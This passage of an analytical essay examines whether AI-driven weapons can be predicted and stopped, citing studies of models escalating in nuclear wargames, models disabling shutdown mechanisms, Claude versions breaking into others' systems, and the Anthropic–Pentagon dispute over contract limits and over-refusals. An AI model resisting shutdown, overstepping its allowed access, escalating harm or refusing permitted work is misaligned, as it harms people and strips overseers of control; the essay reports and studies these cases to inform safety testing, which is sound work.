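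Research on command decisions points to the same difficulty with prediction. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. None chose to give way, and most games involved some use of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious. Because the games had no real consequences, the results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend escalation to a real headquarters. They are better evidence that a small change in the situation can make a prediction wrong.

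How much of this applies to weapons depends on their design. A drone whose software only recognises vehicles and steers can't do anything like what Mythos 5 did. Software that plans a campaign, assigns aircraft and revises the plan as things change has much more room to find unintended ways to reach its goal, and using a narrow drone to carry out the plan doesn't remove that risk.

### What stopping requires

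Stopping a machine requires that the order can reach it, that it has a safe state to enter, and that it doesn't treat the order as an obstacle. The welding robot receives the order by wire, can safely stand still, and does no planning that a stop could disrupt.

A drone in flight may have neither a working link nor a safe way to stop. Jamming can cut the link, and even if the order gets through, a fixed-wing drone can't hover. It can circle until its fuel runs out, fly home, or come down somewhere with its warhead aboard, and over a town each of these may endanger somebody. Designers can program the drone to abandon its mission when it loses the link, as in the river patrol's order to fly home after five minutes without one, but then an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link.

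The third requirement first arises with goal-pursuing systems. Suppose a planning program ranks routes by the expected number of radars destroyed. A recall would lower that number, so a route behind a ridge, where poor radio reception could block a recall, scores slightly better than one in the open. This can happen even if the program has no wish to survive. The ranking favours plans that are hard to interrupt unless its designers keep a recall from counting as a loss.

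In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested for this effect by giving models a series of simple maths problems in a computer environment due to shut down before the models had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in some cases despite being instructed not to interfere with it. The models may have been following the instruction to finish the problems rather than protecting themselves, but the reason would matter little to somebody trying to stop a weapon.

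A system can also fail to stop because it has no way to. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and then broke into other parties' systems. An engineer who wants a weapon to break off when its orders no longer make sense must give it a way to do so.

The most dependable remedy is a stop mechanism that the planning software can't affect, such as a separate circuit that disarms the warhead. This prevents the attack even if the software is working around its orders, but it doesn't provide a missing communications link or a safe place to land.

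### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A weapon can also fail by stopping when its user needs it to continue. Fear of this failure is central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began over contract terms.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. He called its concerns "understandable" but told its representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

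Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. He objected that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He wrote that the Pentagon hadn't accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

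The Pentagon argues that commanders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier's own conditions make the tool less dependable. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the designation, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

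The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

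This fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could get people killed. But the agency wasn't using the version built for national security work, and the two disputed limits were only contract terms. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no access to the models once the military had installed them.

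Both sides rely on the premise that the model is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic thinks unpredictability is a reason to keep such models out of autonomous weapons, while the judges took it as a reason to let the Pentagon avoid a supplier it doesn't trust. However, the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Changing suppliers may therefore settle who decides, but it doesn't make the replacement more predictable. Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't answer Amodei's objection either, because a model can be unfit for a lawful use.

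The case was still open in November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent reported that month that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

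### Reasons for optimism

Most of the trouble with goal-pursuing agents comes from the breadth of their inputs and actions, and most weapons don't need that breadth. A seeker that only has to tell warships from merchant ships can take one kind of input and give one of two answers. Engineers can freeze its software, test it on tens of thousands of ships and learn in some detail which ones it confuses. When few other vessels are nearby, false alarms would also make up a much smaller share of its detections than they would on a road, where targets are rare among the traffic.

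Hua and Cummings both point out that a machine that still makes mistakes may make fewer than soldiers do. Trials could show this for a frozen classifier on questions of fact, such as whether a helicopter is friendly, but not on whether an attack is worth the harm to people nearby.

Even the broad models are improving. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large drop in a few months, but the rate is still far too high for a weapon. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true.

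### Tests that would settle the question

To show that they can predict a weapon, people have to forecast its behaviour correctly somewhere new. A low error rate in trials isn't enough. Testers could freeze a classifier, write down the error rate they expect in a region and season that its developers never saw, and then measure it with the same ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks as the real place would have. If their forecasts were close on, for example, ten such battlefields in a row, the tool model would fit that classifier well. If the error rate were repeatedly three times higher than forecast, nobody could responsibly launch the weapon where they could no longer stop it.

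Goal-pursuing systems need to be tested on tasks that have no permitted solution and give mixed signals about whether the surroundings are real. Anthropic admits it had never run this kind of test before the incidents. The right behaviour is to stop and report. A system that oversteps in 30% of such runs would almost certainly do so at least once in ten runs. For a system that oversteps in 1% of runs, testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it, and they would have to vary the scenarios to avoid repeating one easy case. Some of the runs should use real vehicles with dummy warheads on a closed range, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is in a simulation.

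To check whether a weapon can be stopped, testers could send the stop order at random moments, including the last seconds before a strike and times when obeying means failing the mission. They would need to record separately how often the order arrived, how often the weapon obeyed it, and where the weapon ended up. A better radio would make the order arrive more often, but it would not correct a planner that had chosen a route behind a ridge, where radio signals are blocked.
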